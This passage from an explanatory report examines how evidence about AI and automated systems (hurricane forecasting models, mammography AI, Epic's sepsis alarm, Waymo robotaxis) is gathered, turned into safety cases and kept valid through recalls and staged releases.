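| Eastern Pacific, position after 5 days | 87.3 | 111.9 | 403.7 |
| Atlantic, wind speed after 3 days | 14.6 | 14.6 | 31.0 |
| Atlantic, wind speed after 5 days | 21.9 | 20.4 | 37.3 |

The main American physics-based model, which calculates how the atmosphere moves, was off by 128.6 nautical miles in its three-day forecasts for the Atlantic, almost twice as much as DeepMind's model.

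Forecasters could see the AI's output when they made the official forecast, so it isn't a purely human benchmark. The three-day Atlantic comparison also has fewer independent data points than its 103 forecasts suggest, because they come from at most 11 storms, and a model that gets a storm wrong at noon will probably get it wrong at six o'clock too. The small number of storms may be why DeepMind's model trailed slightly at five days in the Atlantic but led clearly in the Pacific.

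DeepMind published the model in *Nature* in August 2026. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts for storms in 2023 and 2024 were on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that by 6 September 2026 the model's position errors were up to 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts at five days, while its wind errors were about the same. These figures combine the Atlantic with the Pacific, and the Atlantic had not yet produced a hurricane. The Atlantic had only one hurricane all season, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026).

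Cangialosi, Martinez and James Franklin, who supplied Lowry's figures, all co-authored the *Nature* paper, so they are not completely independent. This matters less than it would in most fields, because the forecasts and best tracks are public and anyone can recalculate the errors. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), written by a team mainly from a French research institute and the insurer AXA, separately compared DeepMind's system with Europe's leading physics-based system. Both systems produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of possible outcomes. DeepMind's ensemble gave a higher probability to the storm's actual position for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025.

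Forecasters still issue the warnings, and they can compare the AI's forecast with those of older models days before a storm arrives. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that when Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, conventional models first showed it heading towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model showed it heading towards the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore. The forecasters would have seen the same disagreement if the AI had been wrong. They also smooth out sudden changes in the predicted track. DeepMind's track for Hurricane Lowell was more accurate than the official one but shifted much more at first, which is a problem for officials deciding whether to evacuate an island.

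### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A model can have the best average accuracy for a season and still fail on the strongest storm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by removing strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI model that learns from records of past weather. They deleted every sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed roughly all storms of Category 3 and above. For comparison, they trained one version on all the data and another after deleting the same number of samples at random.

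They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms. The two comparison versions predicted the storms' growth fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength. The version trained without strong storms predicted that the storms would almost stop growing near the 988-hectopascal limit. When a forecast began with a storm already past that limit, the model predicted that it would weaken. A forecaster relying on this model would have expected a much weaker storm and had no sign that the forecast was wrong.

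The same version did about as well as the others on ordinary weather and on storm tracks, so a standard benchmark would not have revealed the fault. Removing strong storms from the training data for only one ocean basin hurt the forecasts less. A model trained without strong western Pacific storms still predicted some there, apparently by learning from storms elsewhere, and it matched the fully trained version on three of 13 storms.

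Sun and colleagues tested only one AI model but expected others to have the same weakness. Newer results are more encouraging. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found AI ensembles beat the European physics-based ensemble on record-breaking heat in every region and at every lead time they examined. They argue that many earlier studies made AI look worse by comparing single forecasts designed to estimate different quantities. *Beyond the record* (2026) also disputes the claim that AI generally fails beyond historical extremes.

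These findings don't necessarily contradict the experiment with the missing storms. A heatwave can break a record by only half a degree, whereas Sun and colleagues removed three categories of storm. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a closer parallel, an AI rainfall generator that produced storms more extreme than any in its training data, though it simulates plausible storms rather than forecasting real ones.

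Wind strength remains a weakness. Chalumeau and colleagues found that DeepMind's model underestimated peak winds more than the physics-based ensemble did, partly because it was trained on the standard record of past weather, which understates the strongest winds. *TCBench* (2026), a benchmark for tropical cyclones, found that most models had little or no ability to predict when a storm would strengthen rapidly, though models trained specifically for extreme events did better. DeepMind's model helped forecasters predict the rapid strengthening of Hurricane Melissa, a Category 5 storm that struck Jamaica in October 2025. This was an impressive success, but the model's training data included storms of that category.

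### How the Swedish mammography trial worked

Checking a mammogram reading takes longer than checking a hurricane forecast, because nobody knows at the time which women with a clear result have cancer. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over part of that work without more cancers being missed.

The trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported or standard reading, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes. Random assignment made the two groups similar in age, health and everything else that affects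 cancer risk, so the researchers didn't need adjustments like those in studies of driverless cars.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening but before the next one is due. These include tumours that the readers missed and fast-growing ones that appeared later. Counting only the cancers found at screening could have been misleading, because some tumours grow too slowly to ever cause harm, and finding more of them leads to unnecessary treatment. If screening finds dangerous tumours earlier, the number of interval cancers should fall.

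Gommers and colleagues published the results in *The Lancet* in January 2026:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly received a clear result. AI support also cut the number of readings by 44%.

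The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference was not statistically significant. The trial still met its goal, which was to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. That margin was 20%, just above the interval's upper limit of 18%. At the standard group's rate, a 20% increase would mean one more interval cancer for about every 2,800 women screened. A trial would need about 1.1 million women to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction.

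The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% was statistically significant, but it exaggerates how many dangerous cancers the AI caught in time. Readers in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Leaving chance aside, most of the extra tumours would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and considers this a sign of real benefit. This is encouraging, but slow-growing tumours are often small too. Later screening rounds can help settle the question. If the AI mainly brought diagnoses forward, the AI group should have fewer cancers in those rounds.

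Even perfect use of the program's warnings would not have prevented most interval cancers. When researchers ran the version of the program used in the trial on past Norwegian scans, it gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of the interval cancers, which appeared later.

The program is also not clearly superhuman. *ESR Essentials* reports that one AI system, working alone, outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists. The Swedish trial tested radiologists working with AI, and every scan had at least one human reader, so it doesn't show what would happen without human readers. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, came closer to testing this. AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, with a confidence interval from 93% to 104%.

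### A sepsis alarm that failed in a new hospital

Epic, which sells patient-record software, built a program to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used the program, which had never been through a comparable trial. It shows how far a developer's own figures can differ from an outside test, although it was not superhuman.

Epic reported that the program gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without it 76% to 83% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Wong and colleagues reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021 that the figure was 63% in the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. At the alert level they tested, the program missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases even though it raised an alarm in 18% of all stays. Only 183 alarms, or about one in 38, were for patients with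 sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly.

Epic replied that hospitals needed to tune the program before using it. Changing the alert level would have traded missed cases against false alarms, but the 63% doesn't depend on that level.

In 2024 another Michigan team tested the program using only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a common test for suspected infection. It ranked patients correctly only 53% of the time, so much of its apparent skill had come from signs that doctors were already worried. A developer can easily miss this problem because the doctors' orders are part of the records used for both training and testing.

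The Michigan study needed no new patients or equipment because the hospital already had the records. Even so, nobody had required this evidence before the program spread.

### Which conditions do cars, trading and weapons meet?

Evidence was easier to get for hurricanes and mammograms because the right answer became known fairly soon, a fair comparison was available, and people outside the developer could check the results. Screening also had many independent cases, more than hurricane forecasting did. In both fields, someone could catch an error before it did its full harm.

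| Condition | Driverless cars | Automated trading | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth soon becomes known | Yes for crashes, less often for near misses | Yes for runaway orders, no for a weak strategy | Often not, especially about who died |
| Many independent cases | Enough for injuries, too few for deaths | Many orders, very few crises | Few realistic ones in peacetime |
| A fair comparison | Fairly good, after adjustments | Good for carrying out orders, poor for disasters | Hardly any |
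| Outside evaluators | Some, but they rely on the company's mileage | Few, because firms guard their strategies | Few, because armies guard their results |
| Someone can catch an error | Rarely in an emergency | Yes, if automatic limits work | Sometimes, if the crew has time and independent information |

The Swedish method could also be used to test robotaxis. A ride-hailing company that offers both robotaxis and human drivers could assign trips between them at random and record every crash in the same way, which would remove most of the disputes about roads, times of day and unreported collisions. If robotaxis really have 82% fewer injury crashes, each group would need about 3.6 million miles for an 80% chance of showing a difference. Waymo's fleet drives roughly that far in a week. A trial large enough to compare deaths would take far longer.

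Trading firms can already assign orders at random to people or programs, but they have no way to randomise when financial crises occur. Their best equivalent of the forecaster's second opinion is an independent limit that blocks an order before it reaches the market.

An army could copy the hurricane centre's method by running targeting software in the background while human crews work, and recording what it would have attacked. The software would put nobody at risk during the test, and it would face the same enemy as the crews. But its choices would be harder to check than a hurricane forecast, because everyone can see afterwards where a hurricane went. If the software picked out a truck that the crew left alone, the army would have to find out who was inside to judge which was right.

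## How does evidence become a decision to deploy, and how long does it stay valid?

A company about to launch a driverless taxi has crash rates from earlier software, results from simulated emergencies, guards on a few components and a plan for remote help. Each covers a different part of the risk, and somebody has to weigh them together to decide whether to launch. The usual tool for this is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The argument applies to one version of the system in one set of conditions, so it can go out of date when either changes.

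### A safety case for a driverless taxi

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is the main safety-case standard for self-driving vehicles. It lists the topics a safety case must cover but leaves the choice of technology to the company. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), companies check their compliance through both self-assessment and independent assessment.

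Suppose a company wants to launch release 12 of its driving software in Austin. Part of its safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Top claim:** release 12 is acceptably safe to carry passengers on Austin's city streets without a driver | Claims A to D | The four claims leave out an important danger |
| **A.** It will injure people less often than human drivers do on the same streets | Crash record of earlier releases; simulated traffic with release 12 | The simulated drivers make the wrong mix of mistakes |
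| **B.** It handles other people's mistakes at least as well as an attentive driver | Simulated emergencies | The scenarios leave out situations that only a machine finds hard |
| **C.** It stops for school buses and waits until their red lights go off | 3,000 encounters on the road without a violation | Release 11 was driving, and release 12 predicts other vehicles' movements differently |
| **D.** Staff will notice a new kind of failure and restrict the fleet in time | Monitoring records and emergency drills | The monitoring detects only crashes |

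Under the zero-failure rule, the 3,000 encounters in claim C support a violation rate below one in 1,000, but only for release 11. Safety engineers call the doubt about whether this rate holds for release 12 a defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains how to handle a defeater. The company can defeat it, for example by replaying all 3,000 encounters in simulation with release 12 driving. It can reduce the risk by keeping its cars away from schools at the start and end of the school day. It can also openly accept the remaining doubt as a risk of deployment. If the doubt is significant and the company can neither remove nor reduce it, the safety case fails.

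Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure they describe is

weight of evidence = [P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)] / [P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)]

where P(*e* | *c*) is the probability of seeing evidence *e* if claim *c* is true. Suppose release 12 handles 100 school buses correctly. This has a 90% chance of happening if it breaks the rule once in 1,000 encounters, and a 37% chance if it breaks the rule once in 100. The weight in favour of the lower rate is 0.42. After 1,000 correct encounters it would be almost 1. But release 11's record might be equally likely whether or not release 12 has a new fault, and its weight would then be zero, however long the record is. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend rough judgements, such as "low" or "high", over calculated numbers.

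They also want engineers to justify each step from the smaller claims to the top claim. Claims A to D support the top claim only if they cover every important danger. A robotaxi that stalls in front of an ambulance violates none of these four claims, so this fragment needs at least one more.

### What Waymo checks before a release

Waymo does check for stalled cars. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe the twelve criteria the company uses to decide whether a release is ready:

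| Subject | Criteria |
|---|---|
| How the car drives | Avoiding crashes that others start; predicted crash rate; blocking or delaying traffic; obeying traffic rules; behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists; situations likely to cause severe injuries |
| Faults and weaknesses | Hazard analysis; cybersecurity; tests against requirements; bugs, judged by the worst harm they could plausibly cause; unresolved risks |
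| Service on the road | Continuous monitoring, with the option of suspending the service |

Some of Waymo's twelve criteria measure performance, such as the predicted number of crashes per million miles compared with a human benchmark. Others depend on whether engineers have finished a task, such as investigating every bug within the review's scope. Waymo doesn't use a formula to combine them, because it doesn't think anyone can yet add up such different risks.

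The specialist responsible for each method reports on the release, a committee of senior leaders drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board approves the targets before the evaluation, which makes it harder to lower them after seeing the results. A single event can still block a release, and Favarò and colleagues say this has happened.

They don't publish the targets, however. Outsiders know that Waymo compares its predicted crash rate with a human benchmark, but not how far below the benchmark that rate must be for a release to be approved. The people who make the decision also work for the company that wants to deploy. Waymo tries to limit the resulting bias by having a separate team write the safety case and another internal reviewer check it.

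### The Nimrod's safety case

Confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence in favour of what one already believes, is a serious risk in a document meant to argue that something is safe. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft with no automatic fire suppression. A safety case completed the year before had missed this danger.

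*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years (quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance*, London Review of Books). But it was ageing, the air force was using it more heavily, and fuel leaks had been occurring since the 1970s.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how the Nimrod's manufacturers took four years to write its safety case and left 40% of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Hardly anyone at the Nimrod's home base knew the document existed. Haddon-Cave also criticised military safety cases in general for arguing that equipment was safe instead of examining what might make it unsafe.

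Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study safety cases, consider confirmation bias a credible objection. They reject some other criticisms, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", shorten them and give the people who operate and maintain the equipment a major role in writing them. Bloomfield and Rushby value competent outside reviewers but note that they usually get involved only occasionally and late. The two proposals are compatible, because the people who know a system best can write the case and someone else can review it. Bloomfield and Rushby also want engineers to record each doubt and how they dealt with it, and to consider writing a "counter-case", an argument that the system is unsafe.

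UL 4600 also requires companies to state in advance what would show a claim to be false, using safety performance indicators that link a claim to a measurement and a threshold. For claim C, the threshold could be one violation per 1,000 school buses encountered. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that the claim no longer holds once the threshold is crossed. Depending on the danger, the company might then slow its cars, keep them out of certain areas or take the whole fleet off the road.

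Some indicators must give a warning before anyone is hurt. Fuel leaks could have given such a warning for the Nimrod. But an indicator can miss a problem, so a reading below the threshold doesn't prove the claim. Ratiu and colleagues suggest monitoring the indicators too. If a serious accident happens without any earlier warning, the company knows it was measuring the wrong things or too few of them.

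### Who has to show what to whom

The government's role in the decision varies widely:

| Rules | Who decides | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law | The manufacturer, which certifies its own vehicles | That the vehicle meets equipment standards, such as those for brakes and airbags |
| California | The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), plus a second regulator for passenger services | That the car is ready for driverless use in specified places and conditions |
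| EU Regulation 2022/1426, for fully automated vehicles | A national authority, before sale | That the system poses no unreasonable risk, through documents, audits and tests |
| UN Regulation 157, for automated lane-keeping | A national authority in countries that apply it | The same, for a car whose driver must take over on request |

Federal standards in the US include no test of how well software drives. NHTSA can investigate a defect and order a recall, but it doesn't approve cars before they go on sale. States can add their own controls, as when California's DMV approved a revised operating domain for Waymo in November 2025. A bill in Congress, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require makers of automated trucks to produce a safety case showing that their trucks are at least as safe as conventional ones. UL Standards & Engagement supports the requirement, though it has an interest in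 the outcome because it publishes UL 4600.

Under European type approval, an authority checks the system before it is sold, but it still can't observe a very low death rate by then. The EU regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an example of an acceptable limit. By the zero-failure rule, showing this through driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. At 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, almost three times as far as Waymo had driven by June 2026. The authority therefore has to rely heavily on simulation, track tests and the company's argument.

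*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that the EU and UN regulations both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. It criticises the UN regulation for not tying that baseline to the conditions in which the system operates. A broader draft UN regulation on automated driving would require a safety case and an audit of the company's safety management. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it for a vote in June.

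The EU's AI Act adds only limited requirements for high-stakes uses. The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Even once those duties apply, the Act will leave vehicles largely to type-approval law. It excludes military systems and doesn't list automated trading as a high-risk use.

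### How a software update broke a school bus rule

Approval does not stay valid indefinitely. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) argues that companies must use data from the road to show that a system still meets its safety criteria. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the company repeats its review before it releases safety-relevant software updates, expands into new areas or introduces new vehicles. However, the review did not prevent a new release from introducing a fault in August 2025.

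American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. Waymo's cars had a feature that moved them if they were blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. As at Knight Capital, new code made an old function dangerous. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and some cars stopped for a school bus but then drove on because the software wrongly classified them as blocking it.

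Waymo gave most of this chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues the release |
| Mid-September | Most of the fleet receives it |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then continues before the stop arm folds in; this is the first known case |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in violations and find the cause; NHTSA opens an investigation |
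| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to issue a fix outside the normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars |
| 2 December | The Safety Board decides on a recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA announces a query into whether the fix worked |

The recall came after the repair because American regulators call any formal correction of a safety defect a recall, even a software update that every car has already received.

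Austin's school district documented 19 violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one, a car stopped briefly, then moved off while a student was crossing. Atlanta's schools recorded six more. NHTSA's new query covers 2,895 vehicles, and the regulator says most of the incidents it identified happened after the fix was complete.

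In its recall report, Waymo emphasised that no collisions had occurred and that the cars could still detect and avoid people. When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, pointed to the company's low rate of injury crashes with pedestrians but accepted that its cars should behave better around school buses. These statements date from 2025, so they don't cover the later violations.

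NHTSA's finding is worrying, but it doesn't show that the fix had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year has passed since the fix. Suppose the fleet encountered six times as many stopped school buses in the later period. Even if the fix prevented 80% of violations, there would still be 20% more violations after it than before. To tell a partial fix from a failed one, investigators need the number of violations per stopped school bus encountered.

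They also need to know what caused each violation. In one case, a remote assistant gave a Waymo car incorrect information about a school bus, which requires a different fix than a fault in the car's prediction software would.

### Floods, new cities and changing streets

Waymo's next major recall involved a much older weakness. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022, so no recent update had caused the problem. Deep water on a fast road is rare, and years of driving had provided evidence mainly about common conditions.

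The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive if flooding was likely. This was a sensible temporary measure because the company could apply it without waiting for new software. However, the restriction relies on weather information and maps, so a car could still encounter an unexpected flood. The permanent fix was still in development on 11 May, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

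Expansion also changes what the cars encounter. Waymo began carrying passengers in Houston and Dallas in February 2026, and in July it was preparing driverless operations in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. Denver gets regular snow, which Waymo's published crash record hardly covers.

Conditions can change even if the company keeps the same software in the same city. Roadworks close lanes, new kinds of scooter appear, and pedestrians may step out more often once they learn that robotaxis usually yield. A company should therefore set a date for rechecking its evidence, even if it plans no update.

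### What Cruise did not make clear

All these checks depend on companies reporting failures accurately. On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Teoh and colleagues say the dragging probably injured her further.

California's DMV said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the vehicle's first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the DMV the full video. On 24 October, the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation of safety information.

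A law firm hired by Cruise reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video for regulators, but that internet problems had interfered and the employees had not mentioned the dragging. The firm did not find that they had set out to mislead the regulators, but it criticised Cruise's leadership and its adversarial attitude towards regulators. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business the following month.

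One crash couldn't establish how often Cruise's cars would injure people. Cruise's incomplete account of the crash weakened its safety case more than the crash itself did, because regulators depended on the company for much of their other evidence.

### Crash reports that people can't read fast enough

Honest reports are of limited use if nobody can analyse them in time. For their IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues had to read hundreds of crash descriptions. They accepted a classification if at least two of the three researchers agreed on it, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They call this method unsustainable as fleets grow.

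The study appeared in July 2026 but covered crashes only to the end of 2024. By June 2026, Waymo had driven more than five times the distance in the study, with newer software. A regulator can't use results that old to decide whether to stop a release that went out last week. Language models can sort reports faster, but the one Jang used missed most of the crashes in which a driverless car hit the other vehicle.

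Teoh and colleagues would prefer companies to submit data that need less interpretation. They propose national mileage figures, one clear record per crash, standard codes for common kinds of damage, and the same crash categories that NHTSA uses for human drivers. They also want each report to state whether the software, a person in the car or a remote operator was driving just before impact, and to distinguish remote driving from remote advice. States should record the exact location of human drivers' crashes too, they argue, so that researchers can compare human and automated driving on the same streets.

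With such a system, a researcher could download the latest data and calculate crash rates immediately. But the system would still miss school bus violations that involve no collision, so regulators would need separate reports of serious traffic violations and of how often the cars encountered each situation.

### Starting small and deciding when to stop

No review catches every fault, but a company can limit the harm by introducing each release gradually. According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo's Safety Board can approve a release for only some conditions, introduce it in phases, cap the fleet's mileage and divide that mileage between cities. Waymo also opens new cities in stages. Its first driverless passengers in Denver and Tampa were to be employees, and in Houston it carried people from a waiting list for about six months before opening the service to everyone.

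Gradual release works best if the company decides beforehand what result will stop it. Suppose the previous release had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's overall rate, and human drivers have 3.77. The company sets a limit for each stage:

| Stage | Stop if injury crashes reach | Chance of stopping a release as safe as the last | Twice the old crash rate | Only as safe as human drivers |
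|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 1 million miles | 3 | 3% | 15% | 73% |
| Next 10 million miles | 12 | 4% | 69% | Over 99.9% |

A tenth of Waymo's fleet could complete the first stage in under three weeks. That stage would probably catch a release that was no safer than human drivers, but it would usually miss one that only doubled the old crash rate. The second stage is much more likely to catch that smaller decline, but it exposes more people to the release.

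Neither stage can test the death rate, because at the American average, 10 million miles would produce only about 0.1 deaths. Crash limits would also have missed the school bus fault, which first appeared after Waymo had installed the release on most of its fleet. The company therefore needs limits on dangerous behaviour as well as injuries. For example, it could halt the expansion if even one car drives past a stopped school bus, and resume only after finding the cause, testing the repair and repeating the stage.
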